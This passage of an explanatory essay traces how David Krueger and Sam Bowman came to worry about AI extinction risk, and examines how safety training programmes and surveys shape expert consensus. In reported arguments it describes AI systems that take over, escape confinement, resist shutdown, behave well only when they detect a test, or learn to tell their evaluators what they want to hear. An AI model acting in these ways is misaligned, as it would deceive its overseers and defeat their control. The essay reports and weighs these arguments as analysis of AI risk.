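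That ranking is hard to check and may place him too high, since Steinhardt had somewhat similar reasons in 2011 and other people may have kept theirs private. But Krueger was certainly early. His expertise can't have produced his concern, because the concern came first. However, what he learned about deep learning convinced him that the danger was much closer than he had thought.

### Hinton's online course

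When Krueger started at Reed College in Oregon in 2007, he thought AI existed only in science fiction. An admirer of the futurist Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that creating AI would be the most important event in human history. Reed had no computer science department, so he took the few courses related to AI. Machine learning excited him until he decided that it was glorified statistics. He concluded that nobody knew how to build a machine that could really think, and that building one would probably take at least a century.

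Krueger nearly found deep learning in the summer of 2009, during a neuroscience placement in Houston. A professor gave a five-minute talk on neural networks, which Krueger thought were a beautifully simple way to model a brain, but the professor then said they didn't work.

In late 2012 Krueger was giving up on a career as a musician and considering graduate school in any of seven subjects. He had signed up for about a dozen free online courses and settled on Hinton's, though he had no idea who Hinton was. Hinton's group had just won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Krueger was even more impressed by a network that wrote text one character at a time. The text rambled, but it included plausible words that the network had made up.

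The lectures also gave him a reason to expect further progress. A program can only make sense of data that it represents in a useful way. In a neural network, different units can stand for different features, so ten units for yes-or-no features can describe 1,024 combinations. Later layers build on earlier ones, for example by combining edges into objects. The network learns these representations from data, and nobody knows how to write good ones by hand.

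Krueger recalls that in one afternoon his estimate of the time until AI fell from a century to a couple of decades. Three years after Krueger watched his lectures, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI no sooner than 2070. Krueger's forecast looks better so far, but it comes from memory, whereas a reporter wrote Hinton's down at the time.

### Where the worry came from

Krueger first feared cheap, stupid programs, not a machine seizing power. As a student he imagined these programs deciding who got a job or a place at a good school, with no appeal for anyone who wasn't rich. He then began to worry that competition would push people to replace themselves with AI bit by bit, even if nobody wanted that result. He thought society was already failing in this way, because people were still starving in a world that could feed them and the 15-hour working week predicted by the economist John Maynard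 Keynes had never arrived.

He also knew that people in obscure corners of the internet were making similar arguments, which he thought were pretty good. He names no website, author or organisation, and he doesn't mention effective altruism in this part of his story. LessWrong would fit his description, but so would other forums where people discussed Kurzweil's ideas. He was never quite convinced that a superintelligent machine would necessarily want to take over, but he thought careless people might well build one that did.

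The common account is therefore about half right for Krueger. He encountered the arguments about extinction risk before he became a researcher, and they shaped his choice of career. But the only person he credits was an admirer of Kurzweil, and there is no sign that a student group was involved.

### First contact with the networks

The earliest document connecting Krueger to the networks is an email to his research group in Montreal, apparently from early 2015. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter on research priorities for AI, and Bengio had shared an article criticising it. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. He wanted researchers to change direction, but he thought political change mattered more, because competing countries and companies would be tempted to use powerful AI whatever the long-term risks. He also recommended a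 set of interviews with researchers on LessWrong's wiki, which he said he had found recently. The thread ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

The email is a useful check on his memory because it already contains the argument about competition that he says he had as a student. It also shows that he was reading LessWrong material within about two years of arriving in Montreal. The word "recently" suggests he didn't know the site well, although he could have read it for years without finding a particular page.

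By 2016 Krueger was commenting on LessWrong under the name capybaralet. *Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, a post that appears to be his, was online by August 2017. His internship at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford is unlikely to have begun before 2015, because his supervisor, Evans, joined the institute that year, according to Evans's CV (2020). By 2016 Evans was managing its AI safety internships, according to the *FHI Annual Review 2016*.

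All of these contacts came after he had chosen deep learning. That doesn't rule out earlier ones, since reading a forum without posting leaves no record.

### What silence meant in Montreal

When Krueger began his master's degree in 2013, he expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not thought about it. He met a few who welcomed that replacement, but he described the rest to the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons by saying that "nobody was really thinking about it".

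Krueger remembers an evening when a labmate asked what would happen after people built superhuman AI. He answered that it would eat the earth, and what came next was hard to predict. He tried to explain that the system might use the planet's matter for its own projects. His colleagues looked at him as if he were crazy and seemed surprised that he had a view at all.

Krueger told the committee that extinction was a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. If he is right, their silence is much weaker evidence of their opinions than it would be in an open debate. Suppose one researcher in five is privately worried, and half of the worried ones would say so if they felt free to. A researcher's silence would then lower the chance that he is worried from 20% to about 11%. Now suppose the taboo is so strong that only one worried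 researcher in twenty speaks. In a field of 100, the public would hear from one of the 20 worried people, and a researcher's silence would lower the chance that he is worried only to about 19%.

These numbers are invented, and even with the taboo the silent researcher is probably not worried. A taboo makes silence uninformative, so silence isn't evidence of secret agreement either. Krueger also observed that most people hadn't thought about the question. This is another reason not to treat their silence as disagreement, but it also means that nobody else can rely on them to have tested the argument.

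Some evidence supports the claim that AI safety was a taboo subject. Duvenaud, the Toronto professor, also feared for his reputation when he took it up. But Krueger has said elsewhere that attitudes had changed by about 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had made the subject more respectable. At conferences he would tell strangers that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt that they were treating him like a member of a cult. They may have changed the subject because it was still taboo, but they could also have found the idea unlikely and not wanted an argument. Krueger's career is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, since he argued openly with his supervisor and still became a professor.

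A taboo can't explain away the researchers who publicly disagreed. Andrew Ng, another leading deep-learning researcher, compared worry about superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars, and LeCun has always been outspoken. Krueger considers most of the objections he heard very poor. The one he remembers best is Bengio's point that whales have bigger brains than people and aren't superintelligent. But Krueger thinks the danger is real, so he isn't the ideal judge of arguments against it, and he may remember the worst ones best. Bengio also had a better objection at the time, about how slowly machines learned.

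Researchers also had ways of discounting the colleagues who did speak up. In Alignment Forum comments from around 2019, Krueger said he had heard that Stuart Russell was out of touch because he belonged to an older school of AI, that Ilya Sutskever and everyone else at OpenAI were crazy because they thought human-level AI was five years away, and that anyone at DeepMind was just marketing. Each complaint might be fair on its own, but someone who treats alarm as proof of poor judgement will always conclude that no sensible expert is alarmed. Critics see the same kind of selection in the networks, except that there it favours people who are alarmed.

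### The one-sentence statement of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the statement that Krueger had initiated. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other AI researchers signed it, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger believes that the world's leading experts thereby confirmed what colleagues had mocked him for saying.

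Krueger's part in starting the petition is no reason to doubt that the signatories meant it, since people who start petitions usually care about the subject. But as with the paper Hinton co-signed in 2026, the list of names doesn't show who declined or was never asked, so it can't show what share of researchers agreed.

The sentence was also easy to sign because it contains no probability, date or remedy. Researchers who put the chance of extinction at 1% could accept it, as could those who put it at 50%. Krueger now wants to stop the development of superintelligence, but signing the sentence did not mean endorsing that position.

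Some signatures on the list published by the Center for AI Safety gave little new information, because anyone could have predicted that the signers would be sympathetic. Hinton and Bengio had both given public warnings in the preceding weeks. The signers also include Peter Singer, whose moral argument helped inspire effective altruism, and Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. A signature from a specialist who had no ties to these networks and had never mentioned the risk before would be much more informative.

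Specialists of that kind may have signed because the statement, like Hinton's announcement earlier that month, made it safer to express an opinion they already held. But undecided people could also have signed in deference to the famous names, and we can't tell the two groups apart from their signatures alone.

The statement is strong evidence against the narrower claim that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction. A few dozen of the signatories are enough to refute that, however the organisers found them. Krueger had been hearing versions of that claim for ten years, which would explain why he wanted a list.

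### A critic inside the community

By the time of the statement, Krueger was an assistant professor at Cambridge, where he led a group working on deep learning and AI safety. He was also a research affiliate of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023). He now has close ties to the networks. MATS's *David Krueger* page lists him as a mentor, and on the Effective Altruism Forum the account capybaralet has called the movement's habits of reasoning "our own".

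Most of those forum comments are complaints, though. In one, capybaralet objects to effective altruists who say that a project "didn't work" when it merely failed to produce the evidence they wanted. He points out that the same people pay for speculative work on the distant future with no such evidence. In another comment, he writes that the best argument against a strong form of longtermism is "moral cluelessness", the difficulty of knowing whether an action's distant effects will be good or bad.

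Krueger thinks the AI safety community has made "many predictable mistakes" by ignoring structural causes of risk, and in particular by expecting companies to put safety ahead of competition. He argues that everyone may see such a danger coming and still fail to stop it, because each company loses by holding back alone. He had the same worry as a student, and it became the subject of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper he and several others published in January 2025 on how small steps in AI development could add up to an existential risk.

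The argument about competition makes his agreement with the networks more valuable as evidence, because he seems to have reached a similar conclusion partly through different reasoning. The argument doesn't require an AI that schemes against its makers. But it concerns economics and politics, where his training in deep learning gives him no special authority.

He has also challenged an intuition popular on LessWrong. *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (Trazzi, 2023) records his doubts about a story in which a superintelligence is allowed to answer only one yes-or-no question a day, yet works out what the outside world is like by studying rounding errors in its own hardware, and tricks its way out. Krueger's intuition was that a machine could not learn so much from so little, and he wanted researchers to test this by experiment. This disagreement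 with the networks makes the danger look smaller, which few of his others do, while his complaint about companies makes it look larger.

In the same interview he said that the safety community and ordinary machine-learning researchers understood each other poorly. He didn't expect anyone to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, well enough to rule out extinction. He thought countries and companies would therefore have to agree not to build some systems, which would need the support of many people who weren't already convinced. Two months later, Krueger posted *"Publish or Perish"* on LessWrong, urging safety researchers to make their work legible to existing academic communities.

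Following that advice would expose the networks' ideas to reviewers who don't share their assumptions. It would also win allies, which was plainly one of his aims. He told Trazzi that for his own laboratory at Cambridge he wanted talented people who understood machine learning and also understood and cared about the problem. This is a sensible way to hire for a safety laboratory, but it made agreement among his seven doctoral students almost certain, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

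### Evitable and the ethics committee

Krueger later served as a research director at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*, and has since returned to Montreal. In November 2025 he advertised jobs at Evitable, a new non-profit he had founded. Its core message is "AI is not inevitable, it is a political choice". Evitable's first projects were to explain the risks in accessible language, find out which messages work, and get advocates into prominent media. His sister Gretchen, who used to work at OpenAI, volunteers there.

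Krueger has campaigned since then, writing a blog post every day in April 2026 and appearing publicly in Washington with Senator Sanders. Krueger (2026) argued in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that other efforts to make society resilient are meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

Krueger made the technical case behind the campaign in his testimony to the ethics committee. He said that companies are trying to build systems that can do everything people do, but better and more cheaply. Nobody understands how existing systems work, because developers grow them through training instead of designing each part. Tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. Developers therefore try to give their systems the right goals, but they can do this only approximately, and even a small error might lead a superintelligence to take resources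 that people need to survive. Krueger added that even if the companies kept control, AI would replace people throughout society, first in their jobs and then in political decisions.

*Risks from Approximate Value Learning* illustrates the point about testing with a robot that learns to fold towels. The robot has nearly the right values, but each second it has a one in 100 million chance of deciding to take over the world. It would have about a 73% chance of passing a year of safety tests, and on average it would turn on its owners after a little over three years. A company that sold a thousand of them could expect the first revolt in about 28 hours.

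One reply to the example is also that a company could test a thousand robots for a few days and would probably find the fault, though in this case the test itself would do harm. More testing helps find failures that happen at random, but it helps much less with failures that occur only in circumstances the testers didn't think of, or with a system that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Krueger has good reason to say that passing a test doesn't prove safety, and this part of his case does draw on his expertise.

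Krueger's evidence doesn't fully support his claim that no amount of investment should be expected to solve these problems in the foreseeable future. He points out that thousands of papers in the past decade haven't explained how deep-learning systems work. That shows the problem is hard, but it is a poor guide to what a much larger effort could achieve. Steinhardt shares much of Krueger's concern but is still working on the problem at Transluce.

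Krueger told the committee that superintelligence was about five years away unless governments acted. He asked for an international halt or slowdown, and suggested getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them as one simple way to enforce it. He thinks this is feasible because very few companies can make such chips, and he would accept the cost if there were no cheaper way.

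## Sam Bowman's turn from language research to alignment

Krueger feared extinction before he knew any deep learning. Sam Bowman's earliest known public writing on catastrophic risk, by contrast, dates from October 2021, when he was already a professor at New York University and had helped create several widely used datasets. Yet the common account groups him with people who first encountered the arguments as students.

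### From phonology to benchmarks

Bowman started at Stanford mainly as a phonologist, studying the sound patterns of languages. He changed direction after a guest lecture by Richard Socher, whose neural networks were beginning to do interesting things with sentences. Bowman told his former supervisor Chris Potts in *Podcast episode* (2023) that it was the first time he had seen a scientific result and felt he had something to say about it.

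He wanted to know how much such networks understood, so he tested them on inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The best existing set of examples had about a hundred, far too few to train a network. Another had about 5,000. Its creators ran a contest to encourage people to use neural networks, but as Bowman remembers it, none of the top ten or so entries did.

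Bowman and his supervisors therefore paid people online to write new sentences, and collected about 500,000 sentence pairs. Neural networks at first only matched older methods on this data, but cleverer designs appeared within months, and the networks eventually came close to Bowman's guess at human accuracy.

Bowman distrusted the high scores because nearly all the sentences described everyday photographs, so a system could do well by memorising facts about dogs, frisbees and parks. After he moved to New York University in 2016, he and his colleagues built a second set of sentences from ten kinds of text, including news articles and phone calls. They let systems train on five kinds and tested them on all ten. To his surprise, the systems did about as well on the unfamiliar kinds as on the familiar ones.

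He then helped create GLUE, a benchmark that combined nine language tasks, and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Potts and many of his colleagues expected GLUE to be too difficult. One of its tasks used Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Bowman recalls that early papers left this task out because it seemed impossible. Soon afterwards, better-trained versions of much the same systems began to solve it.

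In a 2022 blog post for NYU, Bowman wrote that AI had reached human level on most of the tests that researchers had found credible in 2018 or 2019, and he called the overall pace "pretty shocking". His judgement deserves a lot of weight here because he had helped to set some of these tests before anyone knew how quickly machines would pass them, so he can't have picked them afterwards to support an alarming conclusion. He also knew their weaknesses and had spent years looking for shortcuts behind good scores. But the tests measured skill with language, and even a perfect score gives little idea of what a much more capable system would try to do.

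### Why underclaiming might be dangerous

By 2021 Bowman thought many researchers were describing language models as weaker than they were. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he traced part of the problem to outdated results. In 2017 two researchers altered the passages in a reading test in a way that fooled the best systems but not people. The strongest system they tried scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on one altered version. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on that version, halving the error rate, but other researchers still cited the 2017 failure as if it described current systems.

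Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. On one set of Winograd schemas, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a model from 2020 scored 96%. Someone who read only the papers about BERT would have had a badly outdated idea of what machines could do.

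Other researchers reported misleadingly low scores from tests made only of questions that a particular model had got wrong. That model must score zero on such a test, however capable it is, and similar models will also do badly.

Bowman gave two reasons why this matters. Companies that can see their system working will stop listening to researchers who say it doesn't, even when those researchers are right that it is biased. And people who think current systems can do very little won't prepare for the next ones. He believed that avoiding a catastrophe would require seeing dangerous abilities coming, which is hard if experts keep reporting that the abilities don't exist.

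People wrote to Potts with plans that he considered about as unwise as judging job applications with a model trained on film reviews. He sensibly objected that answering them with a flat "no way" might prevent real harm, even if it understated what was possible. Bowman replied that he had written for other researchers, not the public, and that anyone who evaluated such a tool honestly would reject it anyway.

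Bowman's experience supports the connection he drew between measurement and safety. But accurate measurement is useful whether or not advanced AI is dangerous, so reviewers for a leading conference could accept the paper in 2022 without sharing his concern about catastrophe.

He introduced that concern with four hypotheses, which he took mostly from earlier writing on AI risk:

- The first companies or governments to build highly capable AI might no longer have to answer to anyone.
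- A small error in a system's objective could have terrible results.
- A system with a harmless goal might seek power as a means to it.
- These dangers would be hard to spot because nobody can read a neural network's reasoning directly.

Bowman's sources included Bostrom, Toby Ord and a 2020 paper co-written by Krueger. He thought none of the arguments was conclusive but that, as far as he knew, all of them had "resisted straightforward attempts at falsification". That is weak support, since nobody can straightforwardly falsify a claim about machines that nobody has built. He also said the concern might rest on a misunderstanding and that, if so, language researchers should correct it, because one foundation alone had already spent more than $200 million on the subject.

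### The case for concern in 2022

In the paper, Bowman mostly attributed the concern to "a substantial community" of philosophers, economists and machine-learning researchers. In the NYU post, which announced a new alignment research group, he made the case in his own voice under the heading "Why I'm concerned". He may have been persuaded between the two, or he may already have been persuaded in 2021 and thought sceptical colleagues would respond better to a more detached tone.

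An undated statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Bowman* page falls in between. Bowman expects companies to use increasingly capable systems in high-stakes settings without proof that they are robust, "leading to potentially catastrophic accidents", but he doesn't mention machines that seek power. The page lists him as an assistant professor, so he probably wrote the statement before the launch post.

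Bowman's 2022 argument begins with evidence from his own field, where progress was fast and unpredictable. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, turned out to be good at learning a task from a few examples and at working through problems in steps, although OpenAI had not designed it for either. Companies could predict that larger models would be valuable enough to justify the cost of training them, but not what new abilities or risks those models would bring.

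Even there, Bowman overstated one point. Some researchers said that language models couldn't handle negation, and he replied that ten minutes with a current model would refute them. Potts disagreed, and they later worked out that each was partly right. The models handled "not" well in a natural story but struggled when Potts asked them to reason about it as a linguist would.

Bowman then suggested that another ten years or so of progress might produce human-like behaviour in most language use, reasoning and planning. If deep learning could get there at all, he wrote, it would almost certainly do so within a few decades. One of his reasons was that the computation used in some experiments was already within a couple of orders of magnitude of what a human brain does in a lifetime. His benchmark work is relevant to this forecast, but the comparison with the brain isn't a finding from language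 research. Ajeya Cotra had used it in her "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy. Bowman knew the report and asked on a forum whether anyone was updating it.

He next claimed that people would turn such models into agents. A model wouldn't need training that gave it long-range goals of its own, as long as it could write a plan, carry out the steps and revise the plan when something went wrong. He was right about that, since people now use language models this way every day. He also expected the owners of these systems to gain a destabilising share of wealth and power, and thought a government could assign the equivalent of one censor to every citizen. These dangers don't depend on a theory about machines' goals, but a linguist has no special knowledge of how likely governments are to behave like this.

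Bowman's argument about loss of control is the familiar one that a capable system with almost any goal might seek power and resist being switched off. In his example, a system that maximises a product's profits has a reason to coerce customers and overpower regulators. He had credited the argument to Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in the 2021 paper, and he added no new evidence for it in 2022.

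Bowman did add something on detection. Suppose a company trains a model to be truthful by rewarding answers that its staff judge to be true. A model with little awareness of its situation will probably learn to tell the truth, but one that is aware of who is judging it might learn to say whatever its developers believe. Both would pass the same tests as long as the developers are right. Bowman knew a great deal about how systems get good scores for the wrong reasons, which makes him a good judge of whether such a test could fail. But he wrote that the models of 2022 lacked this awareness, so he had not observed the problem he described.

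Bowman concluded that these risks had only two "hard requirements", that systems be competent enough and that they be too opaque for people to check their reasoning reliably. He could study whether systems met either requirement. But meeting both isn't sufficient for a catastrophe, because a competent and opaque system might have learned roughly the right goals, or might not pursue any goal to extremes. By naming only these two requirements, Bowman made the argument seem more empirical than it was.

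His later work has tested the second requirement. People might hope to supervise language models by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. In forum comments, Bowman discussed experiments in which researchers cut this reasoning short or deleted it. Larger models changed their final answers less, so the written reasoning was at least partly an explanation after the fact. He warned that larger models also find such tasks easier, which makes the result hard to interpret. The result supports his concern about opacity in the models of the time, but it is not evidence about whether models would seek power.

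### "A little, but not really"

Bowman expected his colleagues to ask whether he was really just talking about effective altruism, and he answered, "a little, but not really". He said he had been in touch with people around the movement "pretty often lately", at first because the charity group Giving What We Can had inspired him to give a lot to charities unrelated to AI. The community talked about the long-term course of technology more than most, which "got some of these ideas on my radar". But he thought effective altruists had no special claim on the ideas, and that people could reach the same conclusions from many starting points.

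Bowman says effective altruists introduced him to some of the ideas behind his turn to alignment, so he did not arrive at all of them independently.

He gave no date for his first contact with Giving What We Can, and no known source supplies one. It could have happened while he was a student, because the organisation dates from 2009 and he finished his doctorate in 2016. Even then, it would not necessarily have introduced him to AI risk, since the vast majority of its members' donations in 2014 went to global health and development, according to the University of Oxford. The word "lately" suggests that most of his conversations with effective altruists took place after he became a professor. The common account should therefore not say that Bowman met the arguments in student circles, because the record shows only that he came to the movement through charity and that it helped to draw his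 attention to ideas about AI.

Bowman's connection to effective altruism (EA) may have been closer than "a little" suggests. In a forum comment that appears to date from early 2022, he described himself in passing as "an EA AI prof". The two remarks don't necessarily conflict, since a person can belong to the movement because of his giving and have other reasons to worry about AI. But on the forum he was talking to people who mostly shared the concern, while in the post he was trying to win over language researchers. He thought "clumsy, arrogant presentations" of the basic arguments were putting academics off, so he had a reason to play down the tie, and it is to his credit that he mentioned it.

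Bowman has also criticised people in the networks. He told Potts that when someone disagrees with Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky tends to take it as proof that the other person is wrong and probably foolish. He also warned forum readers that one safety prize would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers because of the large sums, the subjective criteria and the judges from a small, insular community. Because both complaints are about manners and appearances, they show some independence from the community but not that he had looked for flaws in its arguments.

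### Colleagues and money

Bowman thanked many people for conversations that shaped the 2021 paper, including Christiano, Steinhardt, and Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey, who had both worked at Open Philanthropy. Steinhardt also commented on drafts, as did Owain Evans, who had supervised Krueger's internship. Several others he thanked were language researchers with no obvious tie to the networks. Bowman drew on Steinhardt's advice and Krueger's writing, so someone who has already counted their agreement shouldn't count his as a third separate opinion. This caution applies most to his argument about control and hardly at all to his view of how fast language models were improving.

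Ethan Perez, a doctoral student at New York University, fits the common account much better than Bowman does. He came across the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as an undergraduate, then read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discussed his career with one of the organisation's advisers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*. He became interested in debate, a safety technique in which two AI systems argue and a person judges the winner. He could have passed some of these ideas on to Bowman, but neither man is known to have said so. Bowman wasn't his supervisor; FAR.AI's profile *Ethan Perez* names Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela as his advisers. Bowman did not thank Perez by name in the paper, though he added that there were more people to thank than he could list.

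In 2022 Perez led a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, with Bowman's help. Entrants looked for tasks at which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, because such tasks might reveal problems that further progress would make worse. The judges awarded several third prizes but found nothing important enough for first. Bowman reported this result plainly to Potts. He also published a negative result on debate, the technique that had attracted Perez, and an extra round of argument in a follow-up experiment didn't help. These are reasons to trust him to report unwelcome findings, though neither project tested whether advanced AI would be dangerous.

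In the launch post, Bowman disclosed that some of his group's funding came from Open Philanthropy. One grant it recommended, paid through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, provided $40,000 over three years for a dataset and methods for alignment research. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates the grant to June 2022, eight months after the first version of the underclaiming paper, so it can't explain why he first wrote about catastrophe. The funders he named in the paper were the philanthropists Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Apple and the US National Science Foundation. Money from the networks may still have made it easier for him to make a side interest his laboratory's main subject.

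### From New York University to Anthropic

About a dozen researchers joined the new group at the start. Some of its first projects used "sandwiching", an experiment in which people try to complete a task with an unreliable AI model that knows something they don't. If they succeed, the same method might help people supervise systems smarter than themselves.

Bowman told Potts that alignment researchers assume they can separate teaching a model how language and the world work from getting it to do what people want. Potts replied that this left open whose wishes would count. Bowman said that researchers usually leave that question to people who work on AI governance, although he wasn't sure this division of work was entirely right.

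In the post he considered only two responses to the danger. The world could stop all research that might lead to powerful AI, or it could make sure people build and use it responsibly. He preferred the second because a halt, which Krueger now wants, would require unprecedented coordination and surveillance and would sacrifice much of the good that AI could do.

Bowman wrote the post during a sabbatical at Anthropic, one of five places he recommended to job-seekers. He admitted that some of the five were plausibly also doing some of the most dangerous work in the field, but thought that if they were hiring people to work on safety, it was worth making sure they succeeded. The first version of the underclaiming paper came out before his leave began that summer, so it is better evidence of what he thought as an academic not employed by an AI company.

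In February 2023, Bowman was still telling Potts about his plans for the end of the sabbatical. By June he was running a research group at Anthropic, according to Pushkin's *The Mystery at the Heart of ChatGPT* (2023). He wrote on an older version of his homepage that he had extended his leave to at least 2025 and wasn't taking new students, and on a later version that he led a research division at Anthropic.

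Bowman is still officially an associate professor of data science, linguistics and computer science. But he describes his leave as long-term, says he led the alignment group from 2022 to 2024, and writes "when I was active at NYU" in the Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* biography. However, in July 2026, when Microsoft gave the group $25,000 for its research, NYU (2026) named him on its news page as one of the group's three current leaders.

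## Programmes that recruited students and professors

When Bowman launched his alignment group in 2022, people in the networks had been running programmes to draw talented students into AI safety for ten years. No known record connects these programmes with how the five professors first heard about AI risk. The dates rule out a connection for Steinhardt and Krueger, who had both met the arguments before the earliest programme, a summer camp called SPARC, opened in 2012. The programmes matter more for the researchers who came later. Anyone who counts those researchers as experts who agree about the danger needs to know whether a programme persuaded them or chose them because they already agreed.

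The main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose funded projects include MATS, 80,000 Hours and university groups. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of its staff, gives the team's remit as increasing "the amount of talent aiming to prevent unprecedented, globally catastrophic events".

### Gifted teenagers and undergraduates

SPARC is a two-week programme for high school students who are exceptionally good at mathematics, most of them Olympiad winners. Christiano, Steinhardt and three others founded it and invited 30 to 35 students each summer, according to *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016), a grant page that the Future of Life Institute has evidently updated since. The instructors taught the core ideas of effective altruism. Across the summers of 2016 and 2017, they also gave more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety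 and existential risk, including Christiano's "Irresponsible Futurism".

SPARC's director, Yan Zhang, said that the instructors had many conversations about effective altruism but didn't push students to join. But the project for which the institute recommended $88,050 would, according to its summary, emphasise choosing a high-impact career, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration".

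SPARC probably had a better chance than any later programme of creating new concern about AI risk, because its founders chose students for their mathematical ability and few teenagers have a settled view on the subject. It is hard to tell how often it did. The alumni Kumar describes include the founders of a company that makes spreadsheets for finance.

University groups reached more people. The effective altruism group at Georgia Tech, which started in August 2021, ran a reading course on AI risk for 33 participants the following spring. About 30 had never been involved with the group before, and the organisers counted about 15 who finished the course planning to work in AI safety. At that point about 16 university groups were doing a lot on AI safety, including groups at New York University and at Mila, Bengio's institute. By November 2022 there were about 30.

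Georgia Tech's numbers suggest that a reading course can create interest where there was little before. But some participants had already come across AI safety on YouTube or LessWrong, and the plans they announced at the end of the course may not have led to careers in the field. The group also offered a free copy of Russell's *Human Compatible* to anyone who filled in a one-minute form, so the first step took very little conviction. One organiser advised others to leave the words "existential risk" out of their publicity to look more mainstream. By the end of 2022, some organisers of such courses worried that participants might come to believe AI risk was important without understanding why or having faced a strong counterargument.

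### Money for people who already did research

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute offered researchers grants funded by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. The recipients included Moshe Vardi, a computer science professor at Rice University, and Manuela Veloso, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon. The grants may have led them to study a subject they had neglected, or paid for work they would have done anyway. Accepting a grant doesn't show that they feared AI would cause human extinction.

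The grants' results are just as ambiguous. The publication listed under Steinhardt's grant for SPARC is a paper he wrote with his doctoral adviser on "unsupervised risk estimation". "Risk" here is the statistical term for a model's error. The paper shows how to estimate that error on new, unlabelled data, which is useful whether or not one worries about AI catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy also gave fellowships to doctoral students. They had already chosen research careers, but the fellowship could have changed what they worked on. It could also have made some of them concerned about AI safety if Open Philanthropy selected them for technical promise alone, but if it preferred students who were already concerned, it mostly strengthened that concern.

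Professors can also move into AI safety because it offers students and funding, without changing their beliefs. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on why language researchers had taken up mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. "Students need advisors," they wrote. "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A professor who joins the field for those reasons may do excellent work, but their decision to join is not evidence about the risk.

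### Where 217 people first met the ideas

In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked on the long-term future, or might do so later, to find out how people come to such work. Rose (2021) presented the results in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*. Respondents wrote short accounts of how they had first encountered effective altruism or related ideas (usually rationality or Bostrom's work on existential risk), and Open Philanthropy's staff sorted 217 of these accounts by channel.

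Roughly a quarter of the respondents were introduced through personal contact, such as a friend or partner, which was the most common channel. No single person had introduced more than two of them. Others had started with the 80,000 Hours website, Singer's work, LessWrong or Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. At least half of the respondents were 20 or younger when they were introduced, and more than a quarter were 18 or younger. The median year of introduction was 2015.

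About 4% of respondents first encountered the ideas in a class. Nearly all of those were philosophy classes, and only one respondent named a computer science class.

These answers support the common account quite well for the people who gave them, but they can't show how typical those people are, because Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask. Its advisers suggested people who had come to their attention since 2017, and a funder's advisers mostly notice people from the events, forums and organisations they already know. They could easily have missed a professor who had become worried on her own and told only her colleagues.

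The effect could be large. Suppose 1,000 people work on long-term risks, and half came through the networks and half through ordinary research. If the advisers know 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, they will suggest 200 people from the networks and 50 others. The networks then appear to account for 80% of the field when the true figure is half. (These numbers are invented.)

Open Philanthropy's sample affected the answers it got. The effective altruism community's own survey of the same year had about ten times as many respondents, and about 7% of them had first heard of the movement through a podcast, compared with about 2% in Open Philanthropy's survey. Open Philanthropy's staff attributed the difference to having too few recent joiners in their sample.

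The wording also limits what anyone can conclude about AI. A respondent who read Singer on poverty at 17 and began to worry about AI at 25 because of a machine learning paper would count as someone Singer introduced.

Open Philanthropy wanted to know which projects were affecting people it might support, so Rose and a colleague looked for people who had probably been influenced fairly recently. That sample was sensible for a funder, but the survey wasn't designed to measure how much of the concern about AI came from the networks.

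### MATS and the missing comparison group

MATS is now one of the largest training programmes, with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each cohort and an admission rate nearly as low as Harvard's. The mentors choose the fellows. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned analysis that appears to come from inside MATS, describes the application form for summer 2026. Applicants ranked a set of AI risks and were scored from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking matched a reference order. They also listed the safety courses they had taken and said how long they had been involved in the subject.

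If that description is right and the score had any influence, the fellows agree about the risks partly because applicants who ranked them differently were less likely to be admitted. A training programme may have good reasons to want people who understand the field's priorities, but we should then expect its fellows to agree with those priorities.

The funder thinks programmes like this work very well. Hazell (2025), in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, wrote after two years at Open Philanthropy that their return on investment had surprised him. He pointed to frequent surges in applications at several organisations. Applications are an odd measure of success, though, because they show how many people want to get in, and most applicants must have become interested before the programme did anything for them.

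In the forum post *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) argues against taking such figures at face value. She audited 17 programmes, including MATS, using AI to find and extract their claims and then checking every figure against the live page. She specialises in evaluation, is new to AI safety, and says she has no stake in any of the programmes.

| What the programme has published | Programmes, out of 17 |
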